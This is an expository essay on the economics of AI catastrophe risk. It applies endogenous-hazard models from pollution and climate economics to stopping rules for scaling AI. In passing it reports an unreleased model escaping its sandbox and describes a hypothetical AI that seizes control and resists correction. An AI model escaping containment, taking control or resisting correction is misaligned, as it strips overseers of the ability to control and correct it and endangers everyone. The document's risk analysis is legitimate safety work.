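# How much catastrophe risk to accept when scaling AI: stopping rules from the economics of endogenous hazard

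## The decision and the quantities it needs

A stopping rule for AI scaling determines when to stop making AI systems more capable, assuming that each gain in capability brings benefits and some chance of irreversible disaster. The decision-maker, which may be a company or a government with power over companies, has a working system and could build a stronger one. The stronger system might speed up medicine and make people much richer, but it might also end human life or put the future permanently beyond human control. The decision-maker must choose between adding one more increment of capability, such as another model generation, and keeping the current system, without knowing how the next step would turn out.

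Economists studied this kind of choice before AI, mostly for pollution and climate change, where emissions can push a natural system past a point of no return. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked under what conditions society should continue rapid AI progress or stop it, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) and its journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). He aims to identify the quantities that the answer depends on, some of which matter enormously, and does not offer a verdict on AI.

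The danger in these models depends on what people decide to do, which is why economists call it an endogenous hazard. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the same point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), arguing that the chance of ruin from AI is not fixed, because it depends on how developers build the systems and how societies govern them. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, put the idea into symbols in the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026). The probability of extinction rises with the stock of dangerous capability, A, and falls with the stock of defensive capacity, D. Scaling raises A, but it may also raise D, since stronger AI can help with defence, so whether scaling increases or reduces the risk has to be argued case by case.

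### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophe here means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. The Black Death killed around one in three Europeans, and COVID-19 killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, but neither qualifies because people rebuilt after both. Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture uses recovery to distinguish ordinary disasters, which lower living standards for a time, from extinction, which removes everything that later years would have held.

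Lawmakers use the word for much smaller events. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, a bill on frontier AI developers, describes "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Anthropic's draft federal law uses the same thresholds, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Regulating such events is sensible, but limiting their probability to 1 percent is a very different policy from limiting the probability of extinction to 1 percent.

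Finality also changes how people can manage the risk. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied crashes. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, points out that evaluation after the fact is useless when a single failure is irreversible, so assessors have to estimate the risk of each period before it starts.

The definition makes two simplifications. The first is to treat extinction and loss of control to AI systems as one outcome. Jones models only extinction and gives death a utility of zero, but people who lived on after losing control might have lives worth more or less than that. The second is to treat a 10 percent chance of extinction as exactly as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population. The two are equivalent in Jones's model because each individual faces the same chance of dying either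 way. Jones grants that many people instinctively see them as different, and that acting on this instinct could lead to more cautious answers.

### Hazard rate, survival probability, cumulative hazard

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The survival probability is the chance that it has still not happened by some later date. Between the two stands the cumulative hazard, H, which is the hazard rate added up over the whole period. The conversions are

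survival probability = exp(−H)

probability of catastrophe = 1 − exp(−H)

If the hazard is 1 percent a month for a year, the cumulative hazard is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The probability is slightly lower than the cumulative hazard because a catastrophe can happen only once. The difference hardly matters over one year, but over ten years at the same rate, the cumulative hazard reaches 1.2, which is too large to be a probability, and the chance of catastrophe is about 70 percent.

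The cumulative hazard H is useful because hazards, unlike probabilities, can be added. Suppose three companies each run a hazard of 1 percent a month, and a failure at any one of them would cause a catastrophe. Their combined hazard is 3 percent a month, which over a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.36 and a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. A limit that looks strict for one company can therefore allow a large risk across the industry.

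Modellers can also count the hazard per increment of capability instead of per month. If the danger comes from switching on a new kind of system, a developer who takes twice as long over each generation halves the monthly hazard but leaves the hazard per generation unchanged. Elapsed time matters more if the danger comes from running the system day to day.

### Utility, discounting and whose losses count

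To weigh higher living standards against a chance of extinction, a decision-maker needs to measure both on one scale. Economists use utility, a measure of how good a life is at a given level of consumption (the goods and services a person uses in a year). An extra thousand dollars does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so utility rises more slowly as people get richer. The parameter γ, the curvature of utility, measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. When γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and utility approaches a ceiling.

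The ceiling matters more than almost anything else in the subject. Jones sets the scale using what Americans will pay to avoid small risks of death, which implies a year of life is worth around $250,000, or about six times average yearly consumption of $40,000. With today's US consumption set to 1 and death to 0, his utility functions give the following values.

| Consumption, relative to today | Utility at γ = 1 | Utility at γ = 2 |
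|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 55 | 10.0 | 6.98 |
| unlimited | unlimited | 7.0 |

At γ = 2, technology can raise the value of a life from 6 to at most 7 through wealth alone, while the catastrophe reduces it from 6 to 0. At γ = 1, the possible gain from wealth has no upper limit. Two people who agree on every fact about AI can therefore disagree completely about whether to take the gamble if they assume different values of γ. The limit at γ = 2 does not apply to gains from longer lives.

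Pure time preference, written ρ, is the rate at which a decision-maker discounts welfare only because it comes later. At 1 percent a year, welfare a century from now keeps about 37 percent of its weight; at 5 percent it keeps less than 1 percent. Economists commonly discount at 3 to 5 percent. In his Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh accepts such rates for streams of income but doubts them for the survival of later generations: at 5 percent, one life today outweighs eight billion lives five hundred years from now. The choice of rate therefore determines whether extinction counts as the loss of a few decades or of nearly everything.

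Leigh puts the pieces together in a standard formula for social welfare:

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt

S_t equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards, u(c_t) is the utility of consumption at time t, and e^(−ρt) is the discount factor. The integral adds up the product of these terms over all years from now on, and E averages over possible futures. If the path of consumption is known, this averaging replaces S_t with the survival probability defined above. Extinction removes all later utility from the integral, whereas a recession only lowers c_t for a while.

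Whose utility goes into the sum depends on who is deciding. A planner counts everyone's gains and losses, while a developer is a company that counts only its own. If a model kills everybody, the developer counts the loss of its business and its owners' lives, but not the other eight billion deaths. Leigh adds that a developer captures much of the profit from dangerous capability, while many of the benefits of defensive work go to rivals and later generations. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an account of his work from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Jones raises a separate worry that entrepreneurs who build AI may like risk more than the average person does. Even if every founder were timid, developers would still leave out other people's losses. But a developer may not always take too much risk, because it also leaves out most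 of what its customers and the wider world gain.

### Why two simple answers fail

Accepting no risk of extinction would in practice mean never building stronger AI, since nobody can reduce the risk to precisely zero, as Amodei concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from two months earlier, Amodei (2026) mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Stronger AI could bring such cures sooner, and a zero-risk rule would mean giving them up to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster as readily as to avoid a one-in-ten chance. Aviation regulators accept some risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration's limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight-hour, a figure that the AI Futures Project cites for comparison. Zero is the right answer in one case of Jones's model, when the planner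 gives an endless future almost undiminished weight and AI does nothing to lengthen lives. Anyone who starts from a zero-risk rule still has to argue for those assumptions.

The opposite answer is to accept any gamble that raises average consumption. If AI could raise consumption fifty-fold, this rule would accept a 97 percent chance of extinction, because a 3 percent chance of fifty times today's consumption averages one and a half times today's level. Hardly anyone would endorse that. Averaging utility instead of consumption avoids this result only if utility is curved enough. Jones considers a singularity, meaning AI that delivers unlimited consumption at once. With γ at 1 or below, his planner accepts any risk short of certain annihilation to get it, a result he calls "unappealing". With γ = 2 and no improvement in life expectancy, the planner refuses any risk above about 7 percent.

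The phrase "pays on average" also doesn't specify the alternative to the gamble, and a better utility function does not fix this. Accepting a 5 percent risk may be better than never building the system but worse than waiting two years and facing a 1 percent risk. Jones notes that it may be optimal to delay until nobody can lower the risk further, and that calculations like his apply from that point on.

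### Why the question is about the next increment

Stopping today would leave existing AI models and most of their benefits in place. A decision-maker can still choose whether to take the next step in scaling, and should compare the benefits that step adds with the hazard it adds, rather than ask whether AI as a whole is worth the risk.

Judging several model generations as a package can hide one that isn't worth building. Suppose, for illustration, that three successive generations bring gains of 10, 6 and 2, with expected losses from catastrophe of 1, 3 and 5 in the same units. The total gain of 18 exceeds the total loss of 9, but the third generation loses 3 more than it gains, so the best plan is to stop after the second.

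Developers have begun to frame their own procedures this way. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour). Under this proposal, the company would decide whether to continue each run separately.

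The main weakness of thinking in increments is that the steps are not fully separate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI itself, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If one generation makes the next arrive sooner, part of the later generation's hazard should be counted as a hazard of the earlier one.

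### The choice in late 2026, and the order of the work

Companies now face this choice. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training efforts in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment it was running in. Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei opposes a general halt but writes that the company would stop if it no longer believed that anyone could build AI safely, which is a stopping rule of sorts, without a numerical threshold. The AI Futures Project gives 1 percent existential risk a month as an example of a cap, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) works with a ceiling of about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. Both figures are based on how much delay a company or country could tolerate. Neither comes from weighing the benefits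 of further capability against the loss from a catastrophe, which the economic models make possible.

That calculation begins with older models of pollution and climate collapse, which show how to model a hazard that depends on one's own choices. The next step is to estimate how fast the hazard grows with AI capability and how much of it a given decision-maker would remove by stopping. Those estimates are then used to derive a stopping point, the capability level at which a further increase is no longer worth its hazard. The stopping point also depends on the discount rate and on whose welfare counts, so those come next, followed by fat-tailed damage (where the probability of extreme losses falls only slowly as the losses grow) and the value of keeping a choice open while evidence comes in. The decision-maker can then ask whether a pause for safety research would be worthwhile and how far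 a developer's stopping point is from a planner's. The last step is to state the result as a risk limit that an outsider could check.

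## Models of catastrophe from pollution and climate economics

Economic models of pollution and collapse go back to at least the 1970s. *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects* (Cropper, 1976) defines a catastrophe as an unforeseen event that reduces a society's consumption to zero. Some of these catastrophes are temporary, such as radioactive pollution from a nuclear power plant. Others are irreversible, such as accidentally using up a resource that has no substitute, and Cropper models these as shortening the planner's horizon. *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse* (Clarke and Reed, 1994) studies an irreversible collapse whose risk depends on accumulated pollution, so society can avoid some of the risk by polluting less.

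### The common problem

Let x be the stock of pollution, such as the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Consumption, c, adds to the stock and natural processes remove some of it:

dx/dt = Z(c) − F(x)

Z(c) is the pollution that consumption creates each year, and F(x) is the amount that nature clears away. The hazard rate, h(x), depends on the stock. Until the collapse people get utility u(c, x), which rises with consumption and falls with pollution; afterwards they get a lower constant level, u₀, forever. The planner chooses a path of consumption to maximise

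J = u₀/ρ + ∫ e^(−ρt − H(t)) · [u(c, x) − u₀] dt, where dH/dt = h(x)

The first term is what the planner would get if the collapse had already happened. The integral adds each year's surplus over that level, discounted at rate ρ and weighted by the survival probability exp(−H). Setting u₀ to zero gives the welfare formula from Leigh's lecture, with the survival probability written out.

### Cumulative hazard as a second stock

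This problem is easier to solve by hand than most problems with random events because only the date of the collapse is random. Until that date, the planner learns only that the collapse has not happened yet, so a single plan can cover every year in which the world survives. The plan determines the pollution stock, which determines the hazard, which determines H exactly. The planner can therefore treat H as a second stock, alongside pollution, that never falls, and can use ordinary deterministic methods.

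*The Conservation and Exploitation of Vulnerable Resources* (Reed and Echavarría Heras, 1992) sets out this device in general form and traces it to Kamien and Schwartz's 1971 work on when to maintain and replace machines. Reed brought it into resource management in 1987 and applied it to forests that might burn and fisheries that might collapse.

Treating the cumulative hazard H as a stock gives it a shadow price, which is the change in the value of the best plan when H grows by one unit. Reed and Echavarría Heras show that this price is minus L, where L is the value of carrying on from today minus the value after a collapse. Adding 0.01 to H therefore lowers the value of the best plan by 1 percent of L. A planner who can estimate L can compare a small increase in risk directly with a small increase in consumption.

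### The level of the hazard and its slope

The price of the pollution stock itself shows how the hazard affects the best policy. Once consumption and pollution have settled at steady levels, the equations in Reed and Echavarría Heras imply that one more unit of pollution costs

q = [d + h′(x) · L] / (ρ + h(x) + m)

Here d is the harm the extra unit does each year, apart from any collapse, and m is the rate at which the unit decays. The slope h′(x) is the amount the unit adds to the hazard rate. The planner should emit up to the point where the benefit of one more unit has fallen to q.

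The hazard enters this formula twice, with opposite effects. A higher hazard level, h(x), which is in the denominator alongside the discount rate, makes q smaller because the harm from today's pollution matters only if the world survives until that harm occurs. The hazard's slope, h′(x), is in the numerator and makes q larger, because each unit of pollution slightly raises the risk of losing everything in L.

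Suppose the ordinary harm is 3 a year, the discount rate is 2 percent and pollution decays at 1 percent a year. With no risk of collapse, q is 3/0.03 = 100. If there is a 1 percent yearly hazard that nobody can influence, q falls to 3/0.04 = 75, and the planner should pollute more than it would with no risk. If the hazard is still 1 percent but each unit of pollution adds 0.0002 to it, and L is 10,000, the numerator rises by 2 and q becomes 5/0.04 = 125. The planner should then pollute less than it would with no risk. The two effects cancel when h′(x) · L equals d · h(x)/(ρ + m), which is 1 in this example.

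Clarke and Reed's results follow the same pattern, according to Reed and Echavarría Heras's summary of an earlier version of the paper. If the hazard does not depend on pollution, consumption and pollution should be higher than they would be without any risk, and the charge on polluters should be lower. If the hazard rises with pollution, and the collapse is bad enough for this effect to outweigh the extra discounting, consumption and pollution should be lower and the charge higher.

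A high hazard also reduces L, because a society that will probably collapse anyway has less future to lose. The L of 10,000 in the example corresponds to a surplus of 300 a year with a discount rate of 2 percent and a hazard of 1 percent. At a hazard of 8 percent, the same surplus would be worth only 3,000. The planner's effective discount rate, ρ + h(x), therefore depends partly on the planner's own policy. Tsur and Zemel (2007) make this point about global warming in *Climate change policy in a growing economy under catastrophic risks*. Restraint today makes society more likely to survive, which raises L and so gives a reason for more restraint.

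### When the threat of collapse calls for precaution

Because these effects oppose each other, economists had no general answer to whether a threat of collapse should make people more careful. Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010), in *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, found that it depends partly on what the disaster destroys. In their fishery example, the owner sells fish at a constant price, and the stock, s, grows by G(s) a year if nobody fishes. Without a risk of collapse, the owner should keep the stock at the level at which G′(s) equals the discount rate, r. At that level, one more fish left in the sea adds to future catches at the same rate as money in the bank earns interest.

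Polasky and colleagues cross two distinctions. The disaster may kill all the fish, or it may leave them alive in worse conditions, so that the stock grows more slowly from then on. The hazard may be exogenous, meaning that it is the same whatever the owner does, or endogenous, in this case rising as the stock gets smaller. If the disaster kills the fish and the hazard is exogenous, the rule becomes G′(s) = r + h, exactly as if the discount rate had gone up. If the disaster kills the fish and the hazard is endogenous, the rule is

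G′(s) = r + h(s) + h′(s) · G(s) / (r + h(s))

The last term is negative, because a larger stock means a lower hazard, and it may or may not outweigh the h(s) before it.

The table applies their rules to their illustrative growth curves, in which the disaster either kills the fish or cuts the sea's carrying capacity by a quarter. The other numbers, a discount rate of 5 percent and a hazard of 10 percent a year, are chosen only to show the pattern. In the endogenous column, the hazard rises by 0.3 or 1 percentage point each time the stock falls by a tenth of the original carrying capacity. Without risk, the best stock is 47.5 percent of carrying capacity.

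| What the disaster does | Best stock, exogenous hazard | Best stock, endogenous hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Kills the fish | 42.5% (fish more) | 45% with the gentle slope, 51% with the steep one |
| Slows their growth | 47.5% (no change) | 48% with the gentle slope, 49% with the steep one (fish less) |

The bottom row differs because the fish survive the disaster. The owner can still sell them afterward and has no reason to catch them early, so the extra discounting disappears and only the slope is left. De Zeeuw and Zemel reached a similar conclusion for pollution in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*. They found that a risk of damage suddenly jumping to a higher level calls for precaution, whereas models of outright collapse give ambiguous answers.

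Human extinction belongs in the top row, since no asset keeps its value when there is nobody left to use it. The case for restraint therefore has to come from the slope, not from the size of the disaster alone. Still, the fishery model understates the loss from extinction, because the fishery's owner loses only future catches. Reed and Echavarría Heras add a fixed penalty for the collapse to a similar model and find that it raises the best stock, provided that the hazard depends on the stock. A disaster in which people survived under the control of AI systems could fall between the two rows, depending on how much of what they had built was still useful to them.

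Two simplifications by Polasky and colleagues limit these results. The owner's profit is proportional to the catch, so the owner has no preference for a steady income. The owner also knows the hazard function from the start, so the model leaves out learning about it.

### A hazard that persists and a threshold that nobody can see

In the models so far, a given stock of pollution is dangerous for as long as it lasts. Holding the stock x constant keeps the hazard at h(x), so the cumulative hazard grows without limit. This assumption suits dangers that need a random shock to set them off, such as a storm hitting a weakened reef.

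Other disasters happen when the stock crosses a fixed threshold whose position nobody knows. *Accounting for global warming risks* (Tsur and Zemel, 1996) works out the best policy for this case. The hazard then applies to each unit of pollution that raises the stock above its previous peak, not to each year that passes. If the stock has already reached 60 units without disaster, the threshold must lie above 60, and staying at or below 60 is safe.

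Tsur and Zemel found that this kind of ignorance produces an interval of pollution levels at which the best policy is to keep pollution constant. An example simpler than their model shows why. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100 units, and crossing it reduces all later benefits to zero. Holding the stock at x gives a benefit of x(160 − x) a year, which is highest at x = 80. The planner can raise or lower the stock quickly.

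At a stock of 40, the benefit is 4,800 a year. One more unit would add about 80 a year, but it would also carry a 1-in-60 chance of crossing the threshold, which must lie somewhere in the remaining 60 units. The expected loss is one sixtieth of 4,800, or 80 a year. This equals the gain, so a planner who starts below 40 should go up to 40 and stop. The discount rate makes no difference here because both the gain and the loss would last forever.

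Suppose a planner inherits a stock of 60. Raising it would gain 40 a year at a 1-in-40 risk of losing 6,000 a year, an expected loss of 150, so it is not worth doing. Lowering it would give up benefits without making anyone safer, because 60 has already turned out to be below the threshold. The same holds for every stock between 40 and 80. Above 80, the planner should lower the stock to 80, but only because ordinary pollution damage outweighs the benefits there.

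Two planners with the same beliefs and values may therefore be right to hold very different stocks of pollution, just because one took more risk in the past and no disaster followed. If the hazard persisted, the planner at 60 would have a reason to reduce the stock, because every year at that level would be dangerous. The argument for staying at 60 also requires disaster to follow soon after the stock crosses the threshold. If an ice sheet takes decades to show that it has started to collapse, reaching 60 without visible harm is weak evidence that 60 is safe.

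In writing on AI, a step hazard is the danger of advancing to a new capability level, and a state hazard is the danger of remaining at one. A step hazard behaves like the unknown threshold, and a state hazard behaves like h(x).

### How far tipping risk raises the carbon tax

Climate economists have put both kinds of hazard into numerical models. They report the results as an optimal carbon tax or as the social cost of carbon, which is the economic loss from one more ton of emissions. In these models, the optimal tax normally equals the social cost of carbon until emissions cuts reach their limit.

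In *Watch Your Step*, Lemoine and Traeger (2014) modeled a climate threshold whose location is unknown. Their policymaker observes how the climate responds in each period and learns where the threshold cannot be. Crossing it changes how the climate system works from then on, and the cost depends on how well policy adapts. They found that the possibility of tipping raises the optimal tax by a growing amount over time and lowers peak warming under the optimal policy by up to 0.5°C. In *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes*, Lemoine and Traeger (2016) found that allowing for several interacting tipping points nearly doubled today's optimal tax, lowered peak warming by about 1°C, and raised the cost of delaying the optimal policy until mid-century by nearly 150 percent.

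*The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risk* (Cai, Judd and Lontzek, 2017) models a hazard that persists by adding a tipping process to DICE, William Nordhaus's widely used model of the climate and the economy. In the main case, each degree of warming adds 0.35 percentage points to the yearly chance that tipping begins. Once it begins, nobody can stop it, and damage builds up in stages over 50 years on average, ending in a permanent loss that averages 5 percent of output.

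Without the tipping process, the social cost of carbon in 2005 was $94 per ton of carbon, or about $26 per ton of carbon dioxide. Including tipping doubled it to $188 per ton of carbon. This is a large effect for a disaster that is not very severe and, on the best path, has about a 75 percent chance of not having begun by 2150. Most of the expected damage also lies far in the future. When Cai and colleagues compared the two models with no climate policy, tipping made almost no difference to total damage before 2050 and added at most 40 percent, in the late 2100s. It still raised the cost of an extra ton in 2005 by 60 percent.

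Part of the explanation is that the planner discounts losses from tipping at a lower rate than ordinary climate damage. The discount rate on damage from an extra ton of emissions falls from 3.7 to 2.4 percent a year when tipping is possible. Ordinary climate damage is proportional to output, so it is largest when people are rich and best able to bear it. The loss from tipping depends little on short-run economic fluctuations, and cutting emissions works partly as insurance against it. This effect adds to the slope effect, which concerns how likely the loss is rather than when it would hurt most.

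The size of the increase is much less certain than its direction. In every case that Cai and colleagues report for climate risk alone, the cost is higher than in the same model without tipping. But when they also made economic growth uncertain, the cost in the main case fell from $188 to $124, and it ranged from $43 to $477 as they varied the hazard, the damage and people's attitudes to risk and delay. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (Cai and Lontzek, 2019), the published version of this work, also concludes that both kinds of risk change the cost substantially. The size of the increase also depends on which disaster is modelled. *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020), a review of this literature, reports Nordhaus's finding that the possible break-up of the Greenland ice sheet adds only a little to the social cost of carbon.

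None of these calculations involves extinction. If the economy keeps growing, people in 2150 will be richer than people are now even after a permanent loss of 5 percent of output, so a planner can insure against that loss at a moderate price. The price could be far higher for a disaster with no limit on losses, as in models of fat-tailed damage.

### What carries over to AI

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, draws on this line of work in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treating AI capability as the stock that raises the hazard. The accounting changes little. An increment of capability adds an expected loss of the form h′(x) · L for each year that its state hazard lasts, plus a one-time expected loss if the step itself is dangerous.

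The distinction between the level and slope of the hazard also applies to AI, and it explains some disagreements about policy. A developer who thinks that rivals will create the same danger whatever it does faces a high hazard with almost no slope, so under these models it has little reason to hold back. A government that could slow every developer at once would face the same level of hazard but a much steeper slope, and stopping could be optimal under the same equations.

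The physical side of the analogy is weaker because published research, unlike most pollution, does not decay. A company can switch off a model, but other people will still know how to build one. The price formula includes m to account for decay. In the earlier example, setting m to zero raises the price of a unit from 125 to 167, because the unit keeps adding to the hazard for as long as the world survives. A planner who has polluted too much can lower x by emitting less and waiting, but one who has let dangerous methods spread may have no way to lower it.

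Pollution is also easier than AI risk to separate from what people want. A power station can fit a filter and sell the same electricity, but the abilities that make an AI system useful are often the ones that make it dangerous. Safety research is the closest equivalent to a filter. It resembles the fire protection in Reed and Echavarría Heras's forest model, where spending on protection scales down the natural risk of fire at every age of the trees. Gan goes further and treats safety knowledge as a separate stock that lowers the hazard of every later AI model. Producing it takes computing power that could otherwise go to capability research.

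The timing of the benefits differs too. In the pollution models, people enjoy the consumption immediately and live with the pollution afterwards, so extra discounting always favours going ahead. A more capable AI system is more like an investment, because its benefits may last as long as its dangers. A high background hazard then reduces the value of the benefits as well as the value of the future at stake, so it affects the decision less than in the pollution models.

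Climate modellers can also measure warming in degrees, so they can state a hazard per degree and look for evidence about it in ice cores and physical models. AI capability has no agreed unit, and nobody has observed a catastrophe of the relevant kind, so both x and the slope of h(x) have to come from forecasts and expert judgement.

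## Estimating the hazard of AI scaling and what stopping would remove

A stopping rule requires two forecasts of the hazard, one if developers take the next step in scaling and one if they don't. Stopping removes only the difference between them. Most published estimates either assume that developers take the step or average over both cases, so a high probability of catastrophe does not by itself show that stopping would make anyone much safer.

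### Step hazard and state hazard

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, introduced the distinction between step hazards, which come from advancing to a new capability level, and state hazards, which come from remaining at one. A step hazard depends little on how long the advance takes, just as running across a minefield twice as fast does not halve the risk. The unreleased OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox in 2026 is a mild example, since it escaped before any customer could use it. A state hazard builds up over time, because every month that a capable model is in use, it has new chances to act against its developers' intentions and criminals have new chances to misuse it.

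Stopping removes all future hazard if the danger comes only from the steps of scaling up. If the danger comes only from the state, meaning how capable existing systems are, stopping prevents the extra hazard that stronger systems would bring, but today's hazard continues. Removing that too would require switching off existing systems, which is hardly possible once copies of a model are on thousands of private computers.

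The risk from a scaling step can include harm that occurs long afterward. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) describes an AI system that takes control with good goals but resists correction, and that causes human extinction much later, when circumstances have changed. Halting development after the takeover could not prevent those deaths, so the whole risk counts against the step that made the takeover possible.

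### Adding up the two hazards

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* combines both kinds of hazard in an accounting identity. Capability, F, runs from 0, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The state hazard h(F) is the hazard per month at capability F, the step hazard k(F) is the hazard per unit of capability gained, and t′(F) is the number of months that developers spend per unit of capability. If there is no safety research and nobody pauses, the cumulative hazard is

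H = ∫ h(F) · t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

The first integral multiplies the state hazard at each level by the time spent there. Slower progress raises t′(F), which increases this term. The second integral does not depend on time, so the speed of progress does not affect it.

The AI Futures Project puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent if AI develops at full speed between those two levels, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Gan assumes that half of this is state hazard and half is step hazard, or 0.693 each. If developers took twice as long and learned nothing about safety in the extra time, the state hazard would double, the total would reach 2.08, and the probability of catastrophe would rise to 87.5 percent. If they went twice as fast, the probability would fall from 75 percent to about 65 percent. These figures depend on the assumed even split. If the whole 1.386 were step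 hazard, the probability would be 75 percent at any speed.

Stopping is different from slowing down. A developer who stops at some level F\* never reaches the levels above it, so both integrals end at F\*. In exchange, the hazard h(F\*) continues for every month that the existing system stays in use. Over a given period, stopping removes

(hazard of the path ahead) − h(F\*) × (months spent at F\*)

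Stopping early removes much more danger than stopping late, because the second part, the state hazard, is small at the beginning of Gan's scenario and very large at the end. At the start, it is 0.00235 a month, or about 2.8 percent a year. After a permanent stop at that level, the cumulative hazard would take about 49 years to match that of the 18 months at full speed. By the end, the state hazard is about 0.6 a month even after the usual safety research, so a developer who stopped there and left the system running would face a 45 percent chance of catastrophe within a month.

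The comparison favors going ahead in one respect, because the scenario counts no danger after the final level. It assumes that an AI system that capable and still under human control could help keep its successors safe. If some state hazard remained at that level, the full-speed path would also keep accumulating risk.

### Whether faster progress could be safer

The same accounting supports an argument against stopping. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply it to technology as a whole. Let the hazard rate, δ(A), depend only on the level of technology, A, and write Ȧ for the speed at which technology advances. The cumulative hazard over all future time is

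H = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

This change of variables replaces a sum over years with a sum over technology levels. Humanity passes through each level once, and the hazard it incurs there is the hazard rate multiplied by the time spent at that level, 1/Ȧ. The right-hand side is the first term of the earlier identity, extended over the whole future.

If the total hazard is finite, humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely, and faster progress improves that chance by shortening the time spent at every dangerous level. If it is infinite, catastrophe is certain at any speed. A temporary burst of progress may well raise the hazard rate for some years, which makes it look reckless to people living through it, but in this model it never lowers the chance of long-run survival.

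Permanent stagnation is the worst choice in this model. If technology stops at a level with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the cumulative hazard is 0.1 after a century, 1 after a thousand years and 10 after ten thousand, so the chance of survival shrinks towards zero. As an illustration, Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returned the world to 1924 conditions. People would be safer for a while but would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions a standoff would presumably end in disaster.

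That result concerns an unlimited future. At 0.1 percent a year, a century of stagnation carries a 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe, which may be far less than the next few steps in AI would add. A commenter on an early draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, which Aschenbrenner posted online, thought that existing technology carries very little existential risk and that most of the danger usually forecast for this century would come from future inventions. If today's state hazard is 1 percent per century, humanity could expect to survive ten thousand years of stagnation. Much of the disagreement about pausing AI may be about the size of this hazard.

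### Why the hazard might rise and then fall

Faster progress helps only if the future eventually becomes safe, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can buy safety. Technology allows consumption of up to A, and the planner chooses the fraction x that people actually consume. The rest goes on protection, including the income people give up by banning dangerous production methods. The hazard rate is

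δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

Here δ̄ sets the overall scale. For a fixed x, better technology always makes the world more dangerous. The condition β > α means a society could reduce the hazard by holding its consumption constant and putting all further gains into protection.

A poor society spends nothing on protection because extra consumption is worth a lot to it and its future is worth relatively little, so the hazard rises as technology advances. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more. Eventually the planner starts to give up consumption for protection, and the hazard falls. The authors call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a pattern in which pollution rises with income and then declines.

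Whether the hazard falls fast enough for its total over all time to be finite depends on γ, the curvature of utility. At the optimum, the utility gained from raising consumption by 1 percent equals the expected loss from the extra hazard. That gain is proportional to C^(1−γ), where C is consumption. If γ is above 1, the gain shrinks as consumption grows, while the value of the future approaches a ceiling. The hazard must then shrink at the same rate as the gain, and its total is finite. If γ equals 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is time in years, and its total is infinite. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a positive level and catastrophe is eventually certain.

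Their illustration uses γ = 1.5, growth of 2 percent a year and a current hazard of about 0.1 percent a year. The hazard rises for roughly another 25 years before falling, and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden jump of ten years' progress raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. They chose the parameters partly to produce a clear picture, so these numbers show the size of the effect under their assumptions and are not a forecast.

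### When speed itself is dangerous

Step hazard complicates the argument because its total can depend on the speed of development, Ȧ. Suppose the hazard rate is proportional to Ȧ^ζ, where ζ (zeta) measures how strongly it responds to speed. Developers spend 1/Ȧ years on each unit of technology, so the hazard per unit is proportional to Ȧ^(ζ−1). If ζ = 1, speed doesn't affect the total hazard, as in the second term of the accounting identity. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that Jones's models assume ζ = 1. If ζ is above 1, faster development raises the hazard per unit. With ζ = 2, for example, doubling the speed quadruples the hazard per year and halves the time spent on each unit, so the hazard per unit doubles.

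This case seems plausible for AI because a developer who trains two generations in quick succession has less time to study the first before building the second, and the same few experts have to check both. Suppose, for example, that the state hazard is 1 percent a year and that advancing at v increments a year adds 4v² percent a year. The total hazard per increment is then 1/v + 4v percent.

| Speed | Hazard per increment |
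|---|---|
| One increment every ten years | 10.4% |
| One every two years | 4% |
| One a year | 5% |
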